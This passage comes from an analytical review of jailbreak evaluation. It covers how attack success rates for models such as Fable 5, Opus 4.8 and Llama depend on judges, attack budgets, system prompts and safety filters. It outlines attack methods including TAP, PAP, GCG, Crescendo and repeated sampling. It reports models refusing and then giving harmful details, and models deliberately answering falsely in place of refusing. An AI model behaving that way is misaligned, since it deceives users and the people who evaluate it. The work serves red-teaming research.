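An attacker gains nothing from an empty response, so refusing to engage is a defence. The ordinary ASR counts empty responses as failed attacks, which makes it the better measure for someone choosing a model for a public product. The conditioned rate is more useful to a researcher who wants to know what the model does when it engages, especially if the empty responses come from a filter that the developer could change without retraining the model.

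However, each conditioned rate covers only the prompts that one model answered, so the rates may be based on different prompts. Franco nonetheless describes the PAP result as a difference among prompts that all three models answered. The prompts that Fable 5 left unanswered may have been the most dangerous ones, in which case 9.74% underestimates how often TAP would succeed if Fable 5 answered everything. If Fable 5 would have refused those prompts in words anyway, 9.74% is an overestimate.

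Under either attack, Fable 5 would have the same ASR as Opus 4.8 if about 7% of the prompts Fable 5 left unanswered had succeeded. Under TAP, 9.74% of the prompts it answered succeeded, so the empty responses could easily account for its whole lead. Under PAP, only 0.69% did, so Fable 5 would probably keep its lead even if it answered every prompt.

Some of the empty responses probably came from filters. According to Anthropic's developer page *Refusals and fallback*, when a safety classifier blocks a request to Fable 5 at the start, the response has no content. A later version of the page lists Fable 5.1 among the models with such classifiers, but not Opus 4.8. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that the checks run on every request and sometimes block harmless technical work. Franco notes that the study doesn't model production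 filters, but these classifiers were probably active during the tests. If so, the study was partly comparing systems rather than models, because the two Fable models had a filter that Opus 4.8 lacked.

Filters on the documented topics can't explain most of the empty responses. At Fable 5's launch, the classifiers covered offensive cybersecurity, biology and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Cybersecurity makes up about 9% of Franco's requests, but 44% of attempts on Fable 5 got an empty response. Opus 4.8 also left 9% of prompts unanswered. The model's own refusals, filters on other topics or faults in the gateway could account for the rest, and the published results don't distinguish between these causes.

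Filters can also make one model's results appear under another's name. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 includes tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads during a task. In coding tasks, one automated attacker succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 2.68% against Opus 5. A stronger version of the attacker reversed the ranking, succeeding in 56.87% and 90.93% of attempts, respectively. However, a filter had passed 95% of Fable 5.1's requests to Opus 4.8 in the first test and about 64% in the second, and Opus 4.8 had written every response counted as a successful attack on Fable 5.1. The reversal applies to the product, which includes the filter, but it isn't evidence about Fable 5.1's own safety training.

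This kind of switching probably didn't affect Franco's results. Bricken and colleagues explain that software calling the model directly has to request the switch each time, and that otherwise a blocked request returns a refusal.

### Did Fable 5.1 get worse?

Fable 5.1 is the newest of the three models and has the highest ASR under both TAP and PAP. If the change from Fable 5 is real, a company that upgraded would be much more exposed to an attack that takes few resources to run. Franco therefore recommends testing every release instead of relying on results for the previous one.

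The attacker changed as well as the target, which is the main reason to doubt the comparison. Franco tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together, then tested Fable 5.1 some months later with a newer attacker model of similar size. A better attacker model could have raised Fable 5.1's rates even if the target were no weaker. The scorer that guided TAP's search also changed, and since the judges reviewed only what the scorer flagged, a stricter scorer could have left some successes uncounted.

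Franco argues that a stronger attacker should help all attacks about equally, whereas the gap between the two Fable models is large under PAP and "exactly zero" under TAP after conditioning. The TAP gap is not zero, because Franco's own table gives 12.07% and 9.74%, but it is only 1.2-fold, compared with 14-fold under PAP. Still, there is no strong reason to expect equal effects. PAP depends on a single draft, while TAP can discard weak drafts and try again, so an attacker that writes better might well help PAP more.

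Franco also points out that TAP's success rate on child-safety requests nearly halved between the two releases, which a stronger attacker can't have caused. Anthropic's tests without production filters found no improvement in that area, so a change in the filters is one possible reason. Franco is confident about the direction of the overall change but not its size. Franco has not run the newer attacker model against Fable 5, which would settle the question.

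Anthropic's own tests also found Fable 5.1 more likely than Fable 5 to respond harmfully. On single harmful requests, without an attack or production filters, Fable 5.1 gave a harmful response 5.33% of the time, compared with 3.06% for Fable 5. Reviewers found the newer model somewhat more willing to accept framings that made a harmful request seem legitimate. It also sometimes refused the explicit request and then supplied related practical details. Franco saw something similar in a sample of successful PAP attacks on Fable 5.1. About a fifth of the responses began like a refusal or a warning, then gave the attacker what they had asked for.

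Anthropic's figures show a 1.7-fold increase, far less than the 18-fold increase under PAP. The two tests used different requests and judges, so we can't attribute the difference to persuasion alone. The increase disappears in Anthropic's consumer app, where the models receive extra safety instructions. Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses 99.53% of the time there, compared with 99.54% for Fable 5.

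The same kind of test puts Opus 4.8 slightly ahead of Fable 5. In its July 2026 system card for Opus 5, Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 gave harmful responses in 2.54% of cases, about half a percentage point less than Fable 5. Their order was the opposite under TAP and PAP. The different attacks may explain the reversal, but Anthropic also tested without the production filters that probably protected Fable 5 in Franco's tests.

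## Whether the changes of order survive better measurement

Measurement, rather than the models themselves, may explain why Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 ranked in opposite orders in Anthropic's tests and Franco's. Better measurement removes many published reversals, mainly small ones and changes in the order of attacks, but a few large reversals between models remain.

### When two success rates are comparable

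Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an ASR as an estimate of a probability that depends on what counts as success, which harmful requests the tester is interested in, and how the attack is run, such as the number of attempts. They consider a comparison of ASRs meaningful if it has both conceptual coherence, which means that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing, and measurement validity, which means that each ASR measures its own probability accurately.

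A 2023 comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 89% for resampling the plain request under many settings and 31% for GCG. The two rates measure different things, because the testers chose the top-scoring of 392 responses for the first attack but took a single response for GCG. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 attempts about 98% of the time.

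Validity can fail because of the requests. One benchmark listed ten requests as banned political activity, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering them would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case. It can also fail because of the judge. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, then with one attempt per request

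$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems that both have a true ASR of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The expected ASRs under this judge are still different, at 60% and 46%. It follows that the judge catches 90% of real successes on the first system and counts 30% of failures as successes, compared with 76% and 16% on the second.

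The formula also shows that, if the judge flags real successes more often than failures, its errors can reverse the expected order of two models only when its error rates differ between them. When the error rates are the same for every model under a given attack, a higher true success rate always gives a higher expected ASR. The models then stay in the right order, even if the attack looks far stronger than it is.

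The position paper *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) re-examined a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. According to an automated judge, o1 resisted about 87.5% of them and Claude about 78.9%, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p ≈ 0.004). When people labeled the responses, the figures were 92% and 90%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.38).

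Beyer and colleagues also ran two common judges on about 5.3 million responses from 25 models under ten attacks. The gap between the ASRs from the two judges varied by up to 25% across attacks and 24% across models. Because they had no human labels for these responses, they could tell that at least one judge was often wrong, but not which one.

### Why a judge's errors depend on the attack

Attacks change the form of the answer as well as how likely the model is to give one. A plain refusal is easy to recognise, but an answer in code, in a story or in translated fragments is harder to score. Nguyen and colleagues looked at Vicuna's responses to an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. In 31 of 50 cases, the model had only translated the request back into English. A judge that only checks for refusal phrases counts these responses as successful attacks.

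Some attacks also make the model's answers worse. Nikolić and colleagues found in 2025, using harmless tasks with known answers, that jailbreaking reduced accuracy on maths problems by up to 92%. A judge that counts any attempt to answer as a success will rate such an attack much higher than a judge that requires a useful answer.

Souly and colleagues designed StrongREJECT in 2024 to deal with "empty" jailbreaks, in which the target seems to comply but gives no useful harmful information. The judge first decides whether the response is a refusal ($r = 1$) or not ($r = 0$). It then rates how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) the answer is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

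$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

A refusal scores 0. An answer rated 3 for specificity and 4 for convincingness scores 0.625, which counts as a success if the threshold is 0.5.

This method has agreed fairly well with human labels. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judging methods on two labelled datasets. StrongREJECT's written criteria matched the human labels 89.5% of the time on the first dataset and 93.0% on the second, and HarmBench's classifier matched them 88.3% of the time on the first. The best method, JADES, which splits each request into sub-questions, reached 92.3% and 95.2%. General chat models acting as judges can be much less reliable. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026), three of them caught between 6% and 65% of the responses that people had labelled harmful.

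A specific and convincing answer may still be wrong. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) collected 154 responses in which models had deliberately given a false answer instead of refusing. StrongREJECT counted 95.5% of them as successful jailbreaks. Their own method, SEAV, which checks each step of an answer against web sources and then checks the order of the steps, still accepted 42.2%.

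Wu and colleagues then applied SEAV to responses labelled as successes in four public datasets. It rejected 51.0%, 34.7% and 22.1% of them in three datasets and none in the fourth. Nobody has settled whether SEAV or the original labels are right. They didn't re-rank any models or attacks, so their results show that ASRs may be too high but not that any order is wrong.

Whether a wrong answer should count depends on the purpose of the ranking. An attacker gains little from false instructions. But if the ranking is meant to test whether safety training carried over to a new kind of prompt, a model that attempts an answer has failed, even if the answer is bad. HarmBench's rule of counting attempts suits that purpose better than SEAV does.

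*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the most pessimistic results, from an audit with 6,642 human labels across four open models and five attacks. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless responses, four automated judges did little better than chance on average. The human labels cover only responses that a StrongREJECT judge had already flagged, which left out nearly all the easy refusals. That probably explains part of the difference from Mu's results.

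Classification errors depended on the combination of attack and model, so they can create false reversals in model rankings. On responses to plain requests, HarmBench's classifier was right as little as 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and up to 58% of the time for the larger Gemma model.

The audit's most striking change of order, though, was among attacks. Best-of-N, which samples many variants of a request, had the highest attack success rate in one comparison but the lowest after the auditors multiplied each rate by the judge's precision (the share of flagged responses that people also found harmful). More attempts give the judge more chances to flag a harmless response by mistake. But the correction lowers the rate too much when an attack produces several flagged responses to one request, because the attack succeeds if even one of them is harmful.

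### Changing the judge, the attempts and the system prompt

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three models, with 50 requests and three judges: keyword matching, a fine-tuned classifier, and the model Qwen3-30B following StrongREJECT's criteria. The translation attack ranked first with keyword matching, at 96.0%, and last with the Qwen3 judge, at 2.7%. The ranking also changed with the number and arrangement of attempts. Against Vicuna, an attack that rewrites the request led DeepInception, which uses nested fiction, by 64% to 32%. After the researchers cut the rewriting attack's searches from five to one and gave DeepInception five responses instead of one, DeepInception led by 66% to 16%.

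The models' order by mean ASR did not change. The table gives each model's mean over the eight attacks, calculated from the published rates.

| Target model | Keyword matching | Fine-tuned classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 44.8% | 14.8% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.5% | 17.8% | 23.3% |
| Vicuna 7B | 86.8% | 27.5% | 47.3% |

The choice of judge can still change the ranking under a single attack. Against PAIR, Llama 2 is the least robust of the three models by the classifier's scores (60%) and the most robust by the Qwen3 judge's (8%). It is also narrowly the most robust by keyword matching. The judges may not have scored the same responses, because a separate model picked which response the classifier scored. A tester who used only the classifier would have found a reversal between PAIR and GCG that the other two judges' scores don't support.

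Rankings can also change with the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, prepared attack prompts against seven open models in their default state, then reused them after giving the models one of five personalities. The success rate of LAA, an attack that uses the target's output probabilities, rose from 2% to 58% against Llama 2 7B with a conscientious personality. The success rate of AutoDAN, an evolutionary search, fell from 54% to 2% against Llama 3.1 8B with an agreeable one.

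Changes this large can reorder closely related models. By default, LAA succeeds less often against Llama 2 7B (2%) than against Llama 2 13B (14%), but with 13 of 15 ordinary role prompts, such as "data analyst" or "English tutor", it succeeds more often against the 7B model. When Park and colleagues repeated the personality test on two other lists of requests, however, LAA never succeeded against the 7B model. They judged those responses by keyword matching, which usually overstates success, so the judging method is unlikely to explain the zeros. The 7B model's weakness seems to depend on the requests as well as the system prompt.

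A reversal between two generations of Llama is more consistent. Llama 2 7B is more robust than Llama 3 8B under LAA but less robust under AutoDAN, both by default and with all five personalities. The order under LAA is also the same on the two other lists of requests.

### A test for a real reversal

A reversal between two models is probably real if it passes four checks:

1. Both models faced the same requests under both attacks.
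2. The same judge scored all the responses.
3. Under each attack, the gap between the models is larger than the variation from one run to the next.
4. A stricter judge finds the same order under each attack.

The third check is the hardest to apply to published results, because papers rarely report uncertainty and many teams run each attack only once. The sampling error from the choice of requests gives a rough minimum. For two models with ASRs of $p_A$ and $p_B$ on $n$ requests each, the 95% margin on the gap is about

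$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)}{n}}$$

When two models' attack success rates are both near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is about 20 percentage points with 50 requests per model, 14 with 100 and 7 with 400. This margin is somewhat too wide when both models face the same requests, but it leaves out the randomness of the attack itself, which would widen it.

It also leaves out differences in the code. Beyer and colleagues tried several reasonable set-ups of GCG on Llama 3.1 8B and got ASRs from 71% to 85%. On Llama 2 7B, a small formatting error reduced GCG's ASR from 91% to 63%. An error that affects only one model could create a reversal that appears under every judge.

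*A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which the judges were almost unanimous and mostly wrong, so agreement between judges does not prove a verdict correct either. Beyer and colleagues therefore recommend that people check a sample of responses, for example about 100, for each new attack or defence. To confirm a reversal, the sample should include responses from both models under both attacks.

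| Models | Attacks | Gaps in ASR | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 and Llama 2 7B | GCG and TAP | 27 and 51.5 points | Very probably real |
| Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B | LAA and AutoDAN | 86 and 16 points | Probably real; needs a second judge under AutoDAN |
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B | JAIL-CON and Mousetrap | 94 and at least 11 points | Unsettled; one judge, and the second gap may be small |
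| Orca 2 and Vicuna | GCG and TAP | 19.5 and 6 points | Fails; the second gap is within the margin |
| Vicuna and Qwen3-8B | PAP and DeepInception | 64 and 18 points | Fails; the second gap is within the margin, and keyword matching reverses it |

The reversal between R2D2 and Llama 2 7B is the strongest, although HarmBench has no second judge for it. SEAV rejected at most 51% of the successes in any dataset. The reversal would remain even if a stricter judge rejected that share of the successes against the less robust model under each attack and none against the other model. Llama 2's ASR under GCG would fall from 32.5% to about 16%, still well above R2D2's 5.5%. R2D2's ASR under TAP would fall from 60.8% to about 30%, still well above Llama 2's 9.3%.

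Most reversals between nearly tied models fail the third check, including the one-point differences among the Qwen3.5 models and the switch between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 when fewer judges have to agree. Reversals between separate studies, such as the differing results for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, usually fail the first two checks. The reversals that pass or come close have large gaps and involve models with different training, such as R2D2, which was trained against GCG.

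## Experiments that vary the attacker's budget, model and settings

R2D2 and Llama 2 7B rank in opposite orders against GCG and TAP, but HarmBench ran each attack with only one budget, attacker model and set of options. A tester who changes any of these is in effect running a different attack. Several teams have varied them while keeping the method and the target models fixed. In their experiments, the ranking of attacks changed easily, but the ranking of models changed less, and mostly between models with similar scores.

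### Five multi-turn attacks on two budgets

In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five multi-turn attacks in a common framework and ran them on four targets, using 159 requests from HarmBench. Crescendo escalates gradually from harmless questions, and Foot-In-The-Door (FITD) builds on small acts of compliance. The other three rely more on starting again. Chain of Attack (CoA) backtracks when a conversation stalls, ActorBreaker switches between personas, and XTeaming restarts with a new strategy.

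The abundant budget gave each attack its original settings and up to 50 exchanges with the target. The limited budget allowed 10 exchanges, at most three retries per turn and no restarts. Each cell in the table gives three attack success rates (ASRs) in percent: with the abundant budget, with the limited budget, and with the limited budget when three judges all had to agree. The first two rates use the attack's own judge.

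| Attack | GPT-5 | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 24.1 → 24.8 → 18.3 | 61.0 → 57.9 → 45.9 | 72.3 → 73.0 → 63.5 | 74.2 → 79.3 → 67.3 |
| CoA | 81.1 → 45.9 → 11.3 | 83.7 → 62.9 → 34.6 | 97.5 → 84.3 → 40.3 | 92.5 → 80.5 → 44.7 |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2 → 15.1 → 10.7 | 52.2 → 25.2 → 18.9 | 59.8 → 23.9 → 17.6 | 64.8 → 30.8 → 19.5 |
| FITD | 71.1 → 65.4 → 7.6 | 93.1 → 88.7 → 22.6 | 92.5 → 92.5 → 28.9 | 86.8 → 79.3 → 17.6 |
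| XTeaming | 56.6 → 31.8 → 25.2 | 76.6 → 45.3 → 39.0 | 89.9 → 69.2 → 59.1 | 87.9 → 71.7 → 59.8 |

CoA's success rate on GPT-5 falls from 81.1% to 45.9% with the smaller budget, and to 11.3% when the judges must also agree. In this order, each change removes about 35 points. Requiring agreement first, with the abundant budget, lowers the rate to 20.8%, and cutting the budget then removes only another 9.5 points. Crescendo's success rate barely changes with the budget. Its largest change is a five-point increase on GPT-4o with fewer exchanges, which is probably variation between runs.

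This changes how the attacks rank. On GPT-5, FITD ranks second of the five with the abundant budget, first with the limited one, and last when all three judges must agree. The last-place result may slightly understate FITD's effectiveness, because its own lenient judge also helped steer the conversation. The attack may have stopped at responses that the other judges then rejected, when a stricter judge could have made it continue.

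The ranking of the target models changes much less. GPT-5 has the lowest ASR of the four models against all five attacks, with either budget and either way of judging. Zhang and colleagues point out that OpenAI's safety classifiers may contribute to this. The budget mainly changes the size of GPT-5's lead. Under CoA, its ASR is 17 points lower than Llama-3-8B's with the limited budget but only 2.6 points lower with the abundant one, because the abundant budget pushes every rate towards 100%.

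Among the models ranked below GPT-5, cutting the budget swaps two neighbouring models under three of the attacks, but the gaps are all within the margin of error for 159 requests. Changing the attack has a larger effect. With the limited budget, Llama-3-8B is 26 points more robust than GPT-4o under XTeaming but nine points less robust under FITD. The evidence for this reversal is weak, because the nine-point gap just exceeds the margin of about eight points and shrinks to five when all three judges must agree.

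### Asking the same question 80 times

The attacker's budget matters even without a jailbreak technique. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, sent 100 undisguised harmful requests to six models, repeating each up to 80 times. They counted a request as a success if any response was harmful.

| Target model | 5 tries | 15 tries | 36 tries | 80 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 58% | 83% | 94% | 98% |
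| GPT-3.5 | 46% | 56% | 63% | 67% |
| Llama 3 | 16% | 22% | 26% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 7% | 8% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5% | 5% | 6% | 9% |
| Llama 2 | 4% | 7% | 9% | 9% |

On Vicuna, repeating the plain request 80 times succeeded more often than any of the four attacks in which a language model helps write the prompts, with the same number of queries. The three weakest models keep their order at every budget, but the order of the other three changes. Llama 2 is the most robust after five tries, Claude Sonnet 4 is the most robust after 15 or 36, and the two tie after 80. These three models are never more than three requests apart, so the changes could easily be due to chance.

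If every request had the same chance $p$ of succeeding on each independent try, the ASR after $n$ tries would be $1-(1-p)^n$. Vicuna's 58% after five tries implies a $p$ of about 16%, which predicts 93% after 15 tries, above the measured 83%. Llama 2's 4% after five tries implies a $p$ of about 0.8%, which predicts 48% after 80 tries, far above the measured 9%.

The formula fails because requests differ in difficulty. If request $i$ has its own chance $p_i$ of succeeding, the ASR over $M$ requests is

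$$\mathrm{ASR}(n) = 1 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(1-p_i)^n$$

The easy requests succeed within the first few tries, and later tries help only with requests whose $p_i$ is small. Llama 2 seems to answer a few of the requests readily and the rest almost never, and some of those few may be false positives from the judge.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out what shape the average curve should take. For any single request, the chance that all tries fail shrinks exponentially. But suppose the requests include many very hard ones, so that the density of $p$ near zero is about $C\,p^{\,b-1}$ for some constants $C$ and $b$. The share of requests that never succeed in $n$ tries is then

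$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,C\,p^{\,b-1}\,dp \;\approx\; C\,\Gamma(b)\,n^{-b}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, so $\Gamma(b)$ is just a constant. This is a power law, which falls much more slowly than an exponential. If $b$ is 0.3, for instance, doubling the number of tries removes only about a fifth of the remaining requests.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on earlier results from repeated sampling against Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 8B. Success rates for individual requests followed the exponential, while the averages for the commercial models followed power laws. The average for Llama 3 8B rose faster than a power law because every request succeeded within the sampling budget, so there were no very hard requests to slow the rise.

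### How two models' curves can cross

Two models can swap ranks as the attacker's budget grows, because the way attack success rises with budget depends on how a model's weakness is spread over requests. For example, attempts on model A might succeed half the time on 10% of requests and never on the rest, while attempts on model B succeed 2% of the time on every request.

| Tries per request | 1 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
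|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5.0% | 9.7% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Model B | 2.0% | 9.6% | 18.3% | 86.7% |

Model B looks more than twice as robust in a single-try test, but it is less robust from the sixth try onwards. A tester who reports only the single-try results would give the wrong advice to anyone facing an attacker who makes six or more tries.

Which attack succeeds more often can depend on the number of tries. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares random changes to letters and capitalization with ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes. On GPT-4.1-mini, the random changes succeed less often on the first try but overtake ADV-LLM by the 15th. After 1,000 tries, the random changes have succeeded on 92.6% of requests and ADV-LLM on 75.2%.

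Feng and colleagues also tried to predict the result of a full run of 1,000 tries from only 100 tries per request. Using each request's observed success rate as $p$ in $1-(1-p)^n$ gave an average error of 12 percentage points, partly because $p$ is zero for any request with no successes so far. Fitting a distribution of difficulty to all the requests together reduced the error to 1.7 points. A tester could therefore estimate whether two curves will cross without running all 1,000 tries.

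The same experiment gives some evidence that the ranking of two models can reverse at a very large budget. After 1,000 tries with ADV-LLM, the ASR is about 75% on GPT-4.1-mini and 100% on Llama-3.1-8B. Under Jailbreak-R1, another trained attacker, Llama-3.1-8B is more robust, but only by 1.3 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and the smaller gap is within the margin of error. ADV-LLM's developers also trained the version used here on Llama-3-8B, a close relative of Llama-3.1-8B, so its success on Llama-3.1-8B may reflect that training more than a general weakness in the model.

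*Risk Under Pressure*, by Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), has the best example of two models switching rank under one attack as the attacker's budget grows. The paper measures that budget in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Two of its targets were Qwen3-4B and SafeRL, a version of Qwen3-4B with extra reinforcement learning for safety. Under PAIR, the original model is more robust when the attacker uses little computation, but SafeRL is more robust when the attacker uses more. After ten queries, PAIR succeeds on 98% of requests against the original and 75% against SafeRL.

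Under GCG, the order reverses at every budget, and SafeRL ends with an ASR of 67% against the original's 36%. This reversal is well supported because both models faced the same 200 requests and the same judge, and the gaps of 23 points under PAIR and 31 under GCG are far larger than the variation over ten runs. The one missing check is a second judge, which matters because the judge used was a general chat model. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that SafeRL's training used attacks in natural language, so it did little to prepare the model for GCG's odd strings.

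The other results are less dramatic. A set of simple fixed templates succeeds about equally often on the two Qwen models (86% and 83%). Three successive training stages of another model, Tulu 3, rank in the same order under GCG, PAIR and the templates, although the last two are practically tied under GCG.

### A better attacker model

In many attacks another language model writes the prompts, so the result also depends on how good that model is. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs, drawn from 22 attacker models and 29 target models. They first removed the attackers' safety training, so that a refusal to take part would not be mistaken for a lack of skill. They tested each pair on 50 HarmBench requests, with up to 25 tries per request, using PAIR, TAP, PAP and Crescendo.

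The attacker's average success rate rises almost in a straight line with its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. More capable targets are generally harder to break. Panfilov and colleagues therefore modelled the ASR on each target as a function of the capability gap $\delta$:

$$\operatorname{logit}(\mathrm{ASR}) = k\,\delta + b, \qquad \delta = \operatorname{logit}(a) - \operatorname{logit}(t)$$

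Here $a$ and $t$ are the MMLU-Pro scores of the attacker and the target, and $\operatorname{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$. The median fit has $k=1.73$ and $b=-0.79$. With these values, an attacker with the same score as its target succeeds about 31% of the time. An attacker that scores 73% succeeds about 72% of the time against a target that scores 50%. If the two models swap roles, the attack succeeds about 8% of the time.

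If all targets followed the same line, the most capable target would always be the most robust, so changing the attacker would change the rates but not the order. Most of the newer models come fairly close to this pattern. But the three Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B are much more robust than their scores predict, and Panfilov and colleagues left them out of the median. Capability is therefore a useful guide to robustness among models with similar safety training, but robustness still has to be measured.

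The study is weaker evidence on whether the robustness ranking depends on the attack, because its main results keep only the most successful of the four attacks for each pair of attacker and target. Where the study reports the attacks separately, PAP and Crescendo do better on the more robust targets, but TAP and PAIR do better overall with the same number of queries. Panfilov and colleagues attribute Crescendo's high success in its original paper to using GPT-4 as the attacker.

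Franco found that Fable 5.1 is less robust than Fable 5, but the later test used a newer attacker model. If that attacker was also more capable, Panfilov and colleagues' curve would predict some of the increase in ASR even if the target had not changed.

A better judge inside the attack matters less, at least when the budget is large. When Panfilov and colleagues gave PAIR different judges to guide its search, the share of requests with at least one success in 25 tries stayed about the same. When they counted only the prompt the judge picked as best, the success rate was higher with more capable judges.

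### Computation and the size of the target

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) varied how much computation both the attacker and the defender used. Most of their targets were classifiers, such as models that sort emails into spam and not spam. An attack on a classifier succeeds if it turns a correct answer into a wrong one, so the researchers didn't need a judge. The models had between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters.

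Attacks on models of every size succeeded steadily more often as the attacker used more computation. Model size affected attack success much less consistently. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest model of one family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a middle-sized model was easier to attack than one with about a fiftieth of its parameters. The models' robustness ranking can therefore change with the task, even when the attack stays the same.

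Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers on attacked examples. This worked well, but when the defender doubled the computation spent on this training, the attacker could keep an ASR of 2% by less than doubling its own computation. Larger models shifted the balance towards the defender, and if that trend continued, attacks would eventually need more computation than defence. On the one text-generation task, harmful requests to Qwen2.5 chat models, larger models were consistently more robust. Howe and colleagues think this is because those models had already received safety training, which larger models learn from more efficiently.

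Measuring an attack's budget in FLOPs can also make a large model look more robust than it is. Ehghaghi and colleagues report that GCG needs 20 times as many FLOPs to succeed on half of the requests against Qwen2.5 7B as it does against the 0.5B version. But the larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each step of the attack takes about 15 times as much computation. Extra resistance accounts for a factor of only about 1.3. The success rates after ten queries, which don't depend on the computation per step, show a real difference under GCG (99% and 73%) but a small one under the fixed templates (99% and 94%).

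### Settings of the attack and the target

Papers often report an attack's success rate only for its best combination of settings. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* tested PAIR with each of three attacker instructions and one, two or three rounds of revision. On Mistral-7B, the best of the nine combinations had a success rate of 69%, while the mean was 39.7%. For 88% of the requests, at least one combination succeeded.

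The position paper treats the 88% as a sign that different instructions break different requests, but some of the increase must come from trying more often. With one round, the three instructions succeed on 19%, 17% and 24% of requests, and at least one of them succeeds on 48%. If their successes were independent, that last figure would be 49%. The paper doesn't compare the 48% with three tries using the best instruction, so it doesn't show how much using different instructions adds.

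In the same data, Qwen3-0.6B and Mistral-7B swap ranks between two attacks, regardless of the settings. Qwen3-0.6B has the higher ASR in all nine versions of PAIR, by 12 points on average. Under bijection learning, which teaches the target an invented encoding within the prompt, Mistral-7B has the higher ASR, whether measured by the best of 36 versions (81% vs. 52%), the mean (16% vs. 7%) or the share of requests broken by any version (100% vs. 85%). Qwen3-0.6B may be too small to learn the encoding well, in which case its greater robustness to this attack comes mostly from its limited capability rather than its safety training.

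The target has settings too, such as the limit on response length, which changed ASRs by up to 30% in Mazeika and colleagues' tests. A short limit may cut off a response before it reaches the harmful part, which probably makes models that begin with long warnings or introductions look more robust. Luo and Han allowed 2,048 tokens to avoid this. Ehghaghi and colleagues, whose tests produced responses averaging only about 180 to 320 tokens, list cut-off responses as a possible source of error. None of these teams published a test of whether the limit changes how the models rank.

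System prompts can change a model's robustness, as the results for Llama 2 7B and 13B showed. The effect also depends on the attack. The conscientious personality raised Llama 2 7B's ASR by 56 points under LAA, but by only four under PAIR and not at all under AutoDAN. In 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack, Park and colleagues found that at least one of five personalities had a higher ASR than the default. This is about what chance would produce, so it doesn't show that non-default settings are especially weak. If all six settings were equally robust, at least one personality would have a higher ASR than the default five times in six, or in 17.5 of 21 cases. The large individual changes are better evidence than this count that system prompts affect robustness.

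Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, seems to matter less for rankings. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) varied it for four attacks and five targets. Changing the target's temperature moved the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 18 points without changing the order of the combinations compared, though the test set of ten requests was too small to detect small changes in order. The judge's temperature had a much larger effect on ASR. When an attack needed ten harmful verdicts in a row to count as a success, raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 lowered Crescendo's ASR from 86% to 32%.

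### What counts as an equal budget

A fair comparison gives every attack the same budget, but attacks that make the same number of queries can use very different amounts of computation, money or time. Whichever unit is used to set the budget will favor some attacks and some targets over others.

| What is equal | Attacks that benefit | Effect on the ranking of models |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the target | Those that do most of their work elsewhere, such as transfer attacks and attacks with a strong attacker model | Treats large and small models alike |
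| Computation | Fixed templates and plain repetition | Makes large models look more robust, because each query uses more |
| Money | Those that use few or cheap tokens | Makes expensive models look more robust |
| Time | Those whose tries can run in parallel | Makes slow models look more robust |

Queries are a sensible measure of an attacker's budget when a provider limits or monitors them. Luo and Han set equal query budgets within each group of similar attacks, citing the cost of queries and the risk of detection. But Ehghaghi and colleagues count one step of GCG as a single query, although each step tests 128 candidate prompts on the attacker's own copy of the target. On Qwen2.5 7B, GCG needs about 18 times as much computation as the fixed templates to succeed on half of the requests, a difference hidden by a limit of ten queries.

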